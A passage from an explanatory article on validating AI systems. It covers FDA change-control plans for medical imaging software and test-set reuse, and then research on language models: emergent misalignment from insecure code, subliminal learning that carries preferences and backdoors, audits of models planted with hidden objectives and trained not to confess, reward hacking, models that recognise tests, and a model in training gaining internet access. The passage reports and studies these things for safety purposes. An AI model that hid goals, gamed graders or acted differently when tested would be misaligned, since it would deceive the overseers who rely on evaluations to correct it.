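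| Measure | Criterion for an update | Original version |
|---|---|---|
| Clips identified as a given view that really show it | 80% | Over 97% |
| Clips of a given view that the software finds | 80% | Over 96% |
| Clips that experts consider suitable for the estimate | 80% | Not published |
| Typical error using the best view or a combination of views | Below 9.2 percentage points | 7.21 to 8.04 |
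| Typical error using a single new view | Below 11.024 percentage points | 7.76 and 8.27 for two existing views |
| Stated uncertainty of the estimate | Meets an unpublished equivalence criterion | Passed |

The "typical error" is the root mean square deviation, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the software and the expert across patients. An update could meet the published criteria and still be less accurate than the original. But FDA's list is not exhaustive, and its guidance recommends comparing each update with both the original and the previous version.

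An average can also hide a few serious errors. If a network were exactly right for 184 of the 186 patients and 50 points off for the other two, its typical error would be 5.2 points, better than the original's 7.21. Other checks might catch such errors. The test of the stated uncertainty included evidence that the errors followed a bell curve, and these errors would not follow one. A doctor might also notice an estimate of 10% for a healthy heart.

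The 186 studies came from three American hospitals. Nearly half came from one scanner model, the Philips iE33, and only two from another, the Philips EPIQ 7C. FDA reports no statistically significant differences in error between scanners, but two studies are too few to show that the software works well on the EPIQ 7C.

AutoEF is authorised only for adults, so Caption Health would probably need a new submission to offer it for children. It would probably also need one to cover ultrasound images taken from inside the oesophagus, which the label excludes. Under the plan, the company cannot sell a retrained network that misses the criteria or that has passed only an easier test than the plan prescribes.

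A reviewer can approve the training recipe because a check follows every training run, as with the Safety Net for collision avoidance. The Safety Net's check covered the whole grid and corrected every mistake, but AutoEF's test covers a sample of patients and can only accept or reject the retrained network. Since the recipe does not determine what function the network will compute, nearly all the assurance about a future version depends on that sample.

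In June 2026, FDA (2026) published an order classifying this type of software, including its change plan. Under the order's binding requirements, called special controls, manufacturers must document the planned modifications and test methods, assess the risks, and tell users what has changed.

### When the plan itself has to change

Caption Health's other product, Caption Guidance, helps users hold and move an ultrasound probe to get good images of the heart. Its first plan came with its original authorisation. The FDA cleared a revised plan in September 2020 (FDA, 2020) and another in January 2025, when the product was named Cardiac Guidance (FDA, 2025).

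The latest plan allows "retraining/optimization/modification of core algorithm(s)", provided the company repeats the verification tests and a test of the whole system. It also allows new heart views, new kinds of instructions to the user, and use on more screen sizes. The public summary mentions acceptance criteria for all these changes but gives no numbers.

The company needed a new submission to extend the list of changes, even though the intended use stayed the same. The new plan included two tests that the 2020 plan lacked. In one, the intended users, including non-experts, try the modified device. In the other, researchers check that changes to the screen or the instructions do not interfere with critical tasks. These tests matter because image quality depends on how a person responds to the software. A retrained network could recognise a good view more accurately and still give instructions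 that beginners find harder to follow.

### One test set, many updates

Even a well-designed test sometimes passes an unfit network by chance. Suppose each unfit update has a 5% chance of passing, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one of k unfit updates passes is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

If all 20 updates are unfit, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. If only two of the 20 are unfit, it is about 10%. A company that kept producing unfit networks and testing them would need 20 attempts on average to get one through.

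These figures assume that each test uses new patients. If the company reuses the same patients, the results are no longer independent, and 20 nearly identical networks would all pass or all fail. The chance that at least one unfit network passes would stay close to 5%, but if the test patients were unusually easy cases, all 20 would reach hospitals.

Reusing a test set causes a more serious problem when developers learn from the results. For example, a test might have 300 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 21 programs that guess at random. The developer learns only whether each program was right more or less than half the time, then reverses the answers of those that did worse and takes a majority vote of all 21. On average, the vote will be right about 58% of the time on the same 300 patients but only 50% of the time on new patients, because the programs are still guessing.

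If the acceptance criterion were 55%, only about one random program in 20 would pass, but the vote would usually pass. Hiding the exact scores would not have prevented this, since the developer never saw them. No honest company would build a product this way, but developers who repeatedly keep whatever improves the test score can do something similar without meaning to.

If a manufacturer plans to reuse test data, FDA asks how it will prevent this kind of bias. AutoEF's plan sets a minimum share of new data in each test set and limits how many times the company may use a test set for the same purpose. FDA has not published either figure, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection the limits provide.

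A small share of new data would not be enough. If a fifth of the 300 patients were new, the vote would still score about 57% on average and pass more than half the time. Reporting the results for new patients separately would give a fairer estimate, although an estimate from 60 patients would be imprecise.

A stricter test for each update limits the total risk of approving an unfit one by chance. If each unfit update has a 0.25% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is at most 5%. By the Hoeffding formula from the landing example, the stricter test requires about 80% more test cases. This 5% limit holds only if earlier results on the same patients do not influence later updates.

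### An update tested on the original patients

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring disease of the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe an update to Fibresolve made under its change plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

The first version used only the scan. The second combines the first version with a new network that also takes the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, so the company changed the architecture and the inputs as well as the weights. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses only the first version.

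The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without IPF correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that neither percentage had fallen by ten points or more. The new version met this requirement easily, but that doesn't show it is better than the old one. The two versions disagreed on about ten patients, and the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. Their reported p-value of 1.00 seems to come from comparing how often each version gave a positive answer,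 which was 63 times for both, rather than how often each was right.

Reusing these patients makes sense because surgical tissue supported the diagnosis in 94.7% of them, and collecting another such group would take a long time. Using the same patients also removes differences between groups. With two separate groups of this size, the uncertainty about the change in the first percentage would have been about three times as large.

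But any peculiarity of the 300 patients affects the test results of both versions. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation. Reusing the patients once is less risky than reusing them many times, but if versions 3, 4 and 5 are also tested on them, the developers will learn more each time about which changes suit these particular patients.

Comparing each update only with the previous version can also allow a gradual decline. Five updates could each correctly identify two percentage points fewer IPF patients than the version before and still pass, leaving the last ten points worse than the original. Comparing every update with the original prevents this, as do fixed limits. Fibresolve uses both, and its fixed limits require it to correctly identify more than 30% of patients with IPF and more than 80% of those without it.

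### What the public summaries contain

Few manufacturers have used these plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 devices in that study, or 5.4%, had a plan. Of those plans, 90% reported a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a way of notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. About a dozen lacked at least one of the four.

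A preprint, *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, scored the public documentation of 34 radiology devices with plans on an eight-point scale based on FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. A low score does not prove that the plan is poor, because manufacturers may leave trade secrets out of the public summary. FDA sees the full plan, but doctors and hospitals have only the summary.

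Even counting the plans is difficult because FDA's records are inconsistent. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the researchers had to resolve conflicts between FDA's database and the device summary by hand. The database entry for Cardiac Guidance, for example, gives "No" for an authorised plan, but in the clearance letter for the same submission, FDA states that it reviewed and cleared one.

None of the public summaries reviewed in the preprint included a measure for continuous monitoring or a threshold at which changes in the data would trigger retraining. This gap matters because problems can appear soon after release. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation.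 The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, though the figures do not show how many came from the networks themselves.

A gradual loss of accuracy is harder to detect. *AEGIS* points out that it does not count as a reportable event, so it will not appear in the FDA's adverse event database. A manufacturer will find it only by continuing to compare the software's answers with reliable diagnoses after release.

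## Language models: training data that passed inspection

A cardiologist can tell whether the label on a heart scan is wrong, but reviewers of a language model have a less definite task. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. A fine-tuning set may contain only a few thousand short texts, so people can read all of them. Two experiments published in 2025 showed that reviewers could do this and still fail to predict what the trained model would do.

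### Insecure code and harmful answers

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each followed by code with a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, which Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes.

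The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards for their interesting results, so 6% is the fairer estimate.

A model fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. The effect also largely disappeared when the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a security course. A reviewer who checked only the code would find the same flaws in both data sets. A reviewer who also read the requests could tell which users had asked for flawed code. Even then, the obvious prediction would be that the model will write insecure code, not that it will give harmful answers about dictators. EASA's checks for completeness and representativeness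 would not help, because they compare the data with the intended operating conditions, and the harmful answers concern subjects outside the data.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. For each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made models broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

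The subtly wrong answers, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because it excluded absurd answers and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

### Replications that failed

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, did so with both random seeds tested. Three others became misaligned with one seed but not clearly with the other. The insecure code was the same each time, so reviewing it could not have predicted the difference, although with only two seeds some of the difference may be measurement error.

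Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the insecure code and on the version for a security course. The model gave misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on the insecure code and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the course version, so the experiment did not reproduce the original difference between the two.

These failures concern insecure code, and bad advice has a stronger effect on small models than insecure code does. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters on bad advice and found misalignment in every one.

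The length of training matters too. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure coding task after eight of 40 steps and showed no statistically significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared soon afterwards. In five of the seven cases where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, stopping early could have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. Their test may have missed a small effect at those points. Even so, the same data set produced quite different models depending on when training stopped. This also happened with the small XOR network, although in that case stopping early gave the wrong function.

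### Why a narrow lesson spreads

The main explanation is that the model learned to imitate many kinds of author before fine-tuning, because predicting their text requires it. Fine-tuning on examples of bad code or advice may strengthen its imitation of a careless or malicious author, which would affect its answers on every subject.

Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Nadaf blocked a set of persona patterns while fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a more selective block during fine-tuning and reports that prolonged training limits the block's success.

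*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned their answers would be afterwards. That fits the explanation, although *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested. If the explanation is right, the broad effect depends partly on patterns already present in the model, which a reviewer cannot find in the fine-tuning data.

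Developers who notice the problem may be able to repair it with little additional training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 200 harmless examples, which removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But someone has to ask the trained model questions about subjects other than code to notice the problem.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They might give it 192, 437 and 362 and ask for up to ten more values of at most three digits. A program discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about animals. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often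 named the teacher's. They called this subliminal learning.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered lists and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4%. The effect was fragile, and the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of answers when the researchers left out the model's standard opening instructions during the test. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, did not pick up the preferences.

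A preference for wolves is harmless, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) and a tendency to hack while carrying out tasks. These results depended heavily on the exact set-up.

A reviewer can identify the flaw in insecure code, but could read all 10,000 lists used for subliminal learning and find nothing to object to.

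### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, summarise it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the output is about. A simplified version for a network with one output shows why:

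1. The teacher starts from the shared weights and changes them by a small amount Δ, a list with one number for each weight.
2. For a given input, let g be the gradient, which lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the original by about g·Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
3. The student takes a step to reduce this difference. Its weights change by η(g·Δ)g, where η is the step size.
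4. To see whether the student moved in the teacher's direction, multiply its change by Δ in the same way. The result is η(g·Δ)², which cannot be negative.

The XOR network y = a·r(x₁ + x₂) + b·r(x₁ + x₂ − 1) shows how this can change behaviour outside the training data. The teacher and the student both start with (a, b) = (1, −2), which computes XOR. Changing the teacher's weights to (1.3, −1.7) raises its output for (1, 1) from 0 to 0.9, so after rounding it computes OR.

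The student now trains on a single example from the teacher, in which the input (0, 1) gives 1.3. A reviewer who rounds this to 1 will find it correct for XOR. The output for that input depends only on a, so training raises a to 1.3 and leaves b at −2. For (1, 1), the student's output becomes 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, which rounds to 1. The student now computes OR instead of XOR, although its training example did not include (1, 1), the only input on which the two functions differ.

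The same example affects a student with a different structure differently. The network y = c·r(x₁ − x₂) + d·r(x₂ − x₁) also computes XOR when c and d are both 1. Training on the example raises d to 1.3, but the output for (1, 1) stays at 0 because both brackets are 0 there. A reviewer therefore has to know which network will train on the example to predict its effect.

The theorem covers a single training step, while real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied a digit-recognition network and found that the pull towards the teacher's trait remained weak but positive throughout training. In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a nearly constant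 direction, and that the student learns a similar shift. Removing this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated almost all of the effect. Different models represent the same ideas by different directions, which would explain why preferences seldom pass between them.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much subliminal learning depends on the starting model. They used small models with known histories, including the PolyPythias, and counted the training runs in which a student's preference rose above that of every comparison student.

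| What teacher and student had in common | Share of runs above every comparison student | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| Not even the architecture (Pythia and OLMo models) | 14% | 2.5 |

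The effect therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it is much stronger with one. The models in the first four rows have only 160 million parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to commercial systems.

### The same numbers, trained differently

The training procedure can determine whether the preference appears at all. Many developers fine-tune with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that they train while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter's rank limits the number of directions in which it can change the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used an adapter of rank 1,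 the smallest possible.

Nief and colleagues had concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of adapters, because it was strongest at medium adapter ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues traced the peak at medium ranks to using one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank. When each rank had a suitable learning rate, the smallest adapters acquired the preference most strongly. Students given 500,000 lists acquired it even when all their weights were trained.

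Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference in each setting, so their figures are close to worst cases. The results still show that a harmless trial run does not prove a data set safe for other uses. A team could train all the weights, see no change in the student, and approve the same numbers for a colleague who uses a small adapter. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that audits of model-generated data consider how developers will train on it.

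### Searching the data set as a whole

No single list reveals the preference, but the whole set may contain a statistical trace of it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists. In three Pythia models, these random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, but in four OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%. An analyst with lists from an unbiased copy of the teacher could therefore notice that some numbers were too common, but could not tell from the frequencies that the numbers had anything to do with elephants, one of the animals in the experiment.

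Ordinary text gives an analyst more to examine. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the teacher's favourite subject. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted the list for an unbiased model's answer, and averaged the results over the data set. They then searched a large vocabulary for the 20 topics closest to that average.

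When they knew which model had written the answers, a term related to the hidden bias appeared among the 20 terms in 97% of cases, with false alarms for other biases in 7%. When they didn't know, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often finds only the general area, such as religion for a bias towards Catholicism. The test was also easy, because every answer in these data sets came from a biased teacher. A few biased answers in a large collection would leave a much weaker trace.

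*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that people cannot see the patterns in subliminal data and have to use the model itself to find them. Egan and colleagues, for example, audit a model's weights for an unknown trait by comparing how the weights change after training on several data sets from one teacher.

### What a random sample can find

Reading everything is possible for 6,000 examples, but not for the text used in the first stage of training. Suppose a collection contains 100 million documents, of which 250 are bad, and reviewers read 10,000 chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one bad document is

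1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

Reviewers would need to read about 1.2 million documents to have a 95% chance of finding a bad one. At one minute each, that would take one person about ten years of full-time work. If they read 10,000 and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident only that the collection contains fewer than about 30,000 bad documents.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad document they read. If they recognise only half, the 2.5% falls to about 1.2%. It falls to roughly zero for number lists from a biased teacher, however many the reviewers read.

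Sampling works much better for common faults. If 5% of a fine-tuning set is bad, a random sample of 100 examples will include at least one bad example more than 99% of the time. The runway labels in the landing example were sampled on the same principle. Sampling is a sensible way to check the average quality of labels, but it is unlikely to find a few documents that could have a large effect.

### Where data review helps

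Developers can run an automatic filter on every document, and it doesn't have to be very precise if they are willing to lose some good text. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the 250 bad documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 225 bad documents and about 100,000 good ones. Checking all of these by hand would be slow, but deleting them removes only about a thousandth of the collection. Developers can also filter out whole topics that the model doesn't need. Paulo and colleagues cite recent work that uses filtering to control what models can do, and a study by Xiao and Aranguri that found it effective at reducing misalignment in realistic fine-tuning data.

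Filtering has to remove most of the harmful material to work well. Paulo and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. They estimated each example's influence by comparing the weight changes it would cause with those that make misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the examples and trained again.

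| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The most influential 20% | About 40% |
| The least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Removing even the best-chosen examples made only a modest difference, because all the remaining examples were still bad advice. Training on 5% of the examples, about 295, produced roughly the full effect. However, in a set with equal amounts of good and bad advice, an ordinary harmfulness classifier told the two apart almost perfectly. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training on correct advice, so checking the examples for accuracy and removing the wrong ones could have prevented the problem.

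Influence scores are more useful for investigating a failure than for preventing one. Calculating them required a model that had already become misaligned and samples of its answers. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports larger benefits, finding that removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced misalignment in every setting tested. The scores work best for the model that produced them, so a supplier's list of dangerous examples may not suit a buyer's model.

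Provenance records, which document where each example came from, matter most when another model wrote the data. If the record names the teacher, a reviewer can check whether it shares a starting model with the student, even when the data look harmless, as the number lists do. If it does, the developers can use a different teacher, which greatly weakened the effect in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The record also makes searching the data more effective, since Jürß and Liò detected far more biases when they knew which model had written the answers.

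A useful record would include the teacher's instructions as well as its name, because the researchers created the preference for owls with an instruction that does not appear in the lists. But a teacher can also acquire a preference through its own training without its developers knowing. Egan and colleagues note that existing defences against subliminal learning require someone to know the trait in advance. When no one knows the trait, reviewers can use the record only to identify which model to examine next.

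## Language models: audits of the weights and review of training runs

When the records raise suspicion about a model, reviewers can study the internal activity its weights produce, question the model and search its training data, although they cannot work out what each weight is for. Researchers call this an alignment audit. Like tracing conventional code back to its requirements, an audit is meant to expose functions that nobody asked for, but the auditor has no list of the model's functions to compare with the requirements.

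Researchers test audits by planting an unwanted behaviour in a model and asking other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model on documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The finished model tailored its answers to score highly, even when this made them worse for the user.

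Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three that had the weights and the training data found the objective. Their methods included searches of the data, behavioural tests and sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting a network's internal activity. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. Because no team had only the weights or only the data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The data were also unusually informative, since they included documents describing the flaws.

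### How a sparse autoencoder works

SMIRK's autoencoder compressed an image into fewer numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activity into *more* numbers, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers build and use one in four steps:

1. They run the language model on a large amount of text and record the values that one layer produces at each word or part of a word.
2. They train a small second network to convert each list of values into a longer list of "features", and to rebuild the original values from the features.
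3. The loss function penalises errors in the rebuilt values and also penalises active features. The second network therefore learns to describe each list with only a few features.
4. People, or another language model, read the passages where a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "flattery".

Suppose a layer has only two values, v₁ and v₂, and the model uses them to represent three topics. Three features can separate the topics using r, the ReLU function from the XOR network.

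| Text is about | Layer's values | Law: r(v₁) | Medicine: r(v₂) | Flattery: r(−(v₁ + v₂)/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Medicine | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flattery | (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Law and medicine | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each feature has a single meaning, unlike either of the original values. For example, v₁ is positive for law and negative for flattery. The second network rebuilds the original values exactly in all four rows by multiplying each feature by its topic's values and adding the results.

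Suppose the layer also produces (1, 1) when the model is favouring a particular government. The autoencoder would rebuild these values perfectly too, but the features would indicate law and medicine. So accurate rebuilding does not prove that the features' names are right. With thousands of values per layer, an exact match like this is unlikely, but a name chosen from a sample of passages may still miss part of what a feature responds to.

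The method also examines the weights only indirectly, by running the model on chosen texts. If none of the texts triggers a behaviour, the feature for that behaviour may stay at zero throughout the audit.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared audit tools on a much larger group of 56 models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They used either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model, PRISM-4, that had it. Models trained on the documents were told at the start of each conversation that they were PRISM-4. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using either a milder or a stronger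 method. They made one model for each combination of behaviour, training material and method of preventing confession.

The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run it questioned one model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if a separate model judged any of the guesses correct. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on every model.

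| What the auditor could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues plain text, outside the chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the *user's* next message, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
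| "Honesty steering": pushing the internal activity towards a pattern associated with honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the weights. Most of their advantage came on models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. On models trained on demonstrations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confession. This is discouraging for audits of real products, because a developer who accidentally teaches a model a bad habit probably does so through examples or rewards, not through documents that describe the habit.

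Tools that read or alter internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder training, but made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The sparse autoencoder tool recorded features on 50 general prompts, which may not have triggered behaviours that appear only in special situations.

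Part of the problem was the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence without improving the audit, because the auditor used them too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. People or a stronger model might have learned more from the same features, so the experiment is better evidence about this combination of tool and auditor than about sparse autoencoders in general.

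Some behaviours were also much harder to find than others. Using conversation alone, the auditor found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When given summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Repeating the same audit mostly finds the easy behaviours again, so five independent audits with a 35.5% success rate would find a given behaviour 89% of the time only if all behaviours were equally easy to find. An auditor would do better to use several different methods.

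### What an unsuccessful audit shows

*AuditBench* measures how often an auditor finds a planted behaviour. It does not measure the false-alarm rate, because every model had one and the auditor always had to make ten guesses. Wrong guesses were not penalised as long as one was right, and a list of ten common failings could include the right one by luck.

An audit's false-alarm rate matters in a design review because most of the models reviewed may have no hidden behaviour. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have one, and an audit detects it 58% of the time. If the audit never gives a false alarm, it will flag about six models and clear the other 94, of which about four will have a hidden behaviour. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 10% to about 4.5%. If the audit also wrongly flags a fifth of the 90 models without a hidden behaviour, it will produce 18 false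 alarms, and only about a quarter of the flagged models will have one.

Even these estimates assume that unknown behaviours are as easy to find as the planted ones. In 2024, the British government's AI institute, AISI, considered how interpretability might support a safety case. Interpretability could be used to detect misalignment, with a red team (people who try to defeat the method) or other evidence to support its accuracy, or it could help remove misalignment. AISI did not expect the safety cases that researchers could sketch that year to justify high confidence. Experiments with planted behaviours provide some of the evidence on accuracy that AISI asked for, and so far the accuracy is moderate.

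There is still a good argument for treating this work as a form of design inspection. OpenAI's experiments with the "toxic persona" pattern gave direct evidence about a cause inside the network. A behavioural test would have shown only the bad answers. Developers also want such tools for practical reasons. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let the interpretability company Goodfire analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.

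The argument against it concerns completeness. A code reviewer can read every line and list the ones that nobody has explained. An auditor using a sparse autoencoder has some features with clear names, some without, and some activity that the features don't reproduce. Even activity that they reproduce exactly may have another meaning, as the two-value example shows. A feature that reveals a problem gives the reviewer something definite to test, but finding no such feature is little evidence about the rest of the network.

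### Approving a training run before it continues

Reviewers can also examine the training procedure while the developers can still change it. In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts by criteria that people have chosen, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the model's code, or another language model that reads the answer.

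An agent can learn the wrong behavior from a correct reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the example of an agent rewarded for collecting a coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A reviewer would find no error in the reward code, but could notice from the levels that both strategies earned the same reward, and ask the developers to move the coin.

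OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

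The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* summarises the initial guidelines, which cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. Besides containment and monitoring, the guidelines include four points about the design of training.

| Guideline | What a reviewer could examine | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
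| Clean the training tasks, using both AI agents and people | Tasks whose tests a model could pass by cheating | The reviewers overlook a way to cheat |
| Adjust graders to penalise cheating | The grader's instructions and its scores on known examples | The grader does not recognise a new kind of cheating |
| Keep the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders | The data that the grader receives | The reasoning changes for another reason |
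| Track whether models recognise tests, and set limits that block progress | Measurements on saved versions of the model | A model recognises a test without showing it |

The last point affects how far reviewers can rely on other evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every evaluation and behave differently in use.

A safety case for a training run has to support a decision about weights that do not exist yet. The FDA also approves retraining in advance, but the retrained model is then tested by an agreed method before release, whereas a language model could do harm during training. Developers therefore have to rely on evidence from smaller runs and from versions of the model saved during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned run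 that August while it trained and evaluated smaller-scale models to gather more evidence of alignment.

This evidence may not carry over to the full run. In the insecure code experiments, one model had almost learned the task before any clear misalignment appeared, so a reviewer who approved the run just before that point would have seen good results. Regular reviews during the run reduce this risk if the developers are willing to stop training.

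OpenAI stopped frontier training in September after a model in training gained limited internet access. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and a ban on internet access during frontier training. These changes limit what a model can do while it learns but do not affect what the grader rewards.

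### Why graders should not see the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring programs check this reasoning for plans to cheat. A simplified example shows the danger of also letting the grader read it and withhold the reward from any model whose reasoning reveals cheating.

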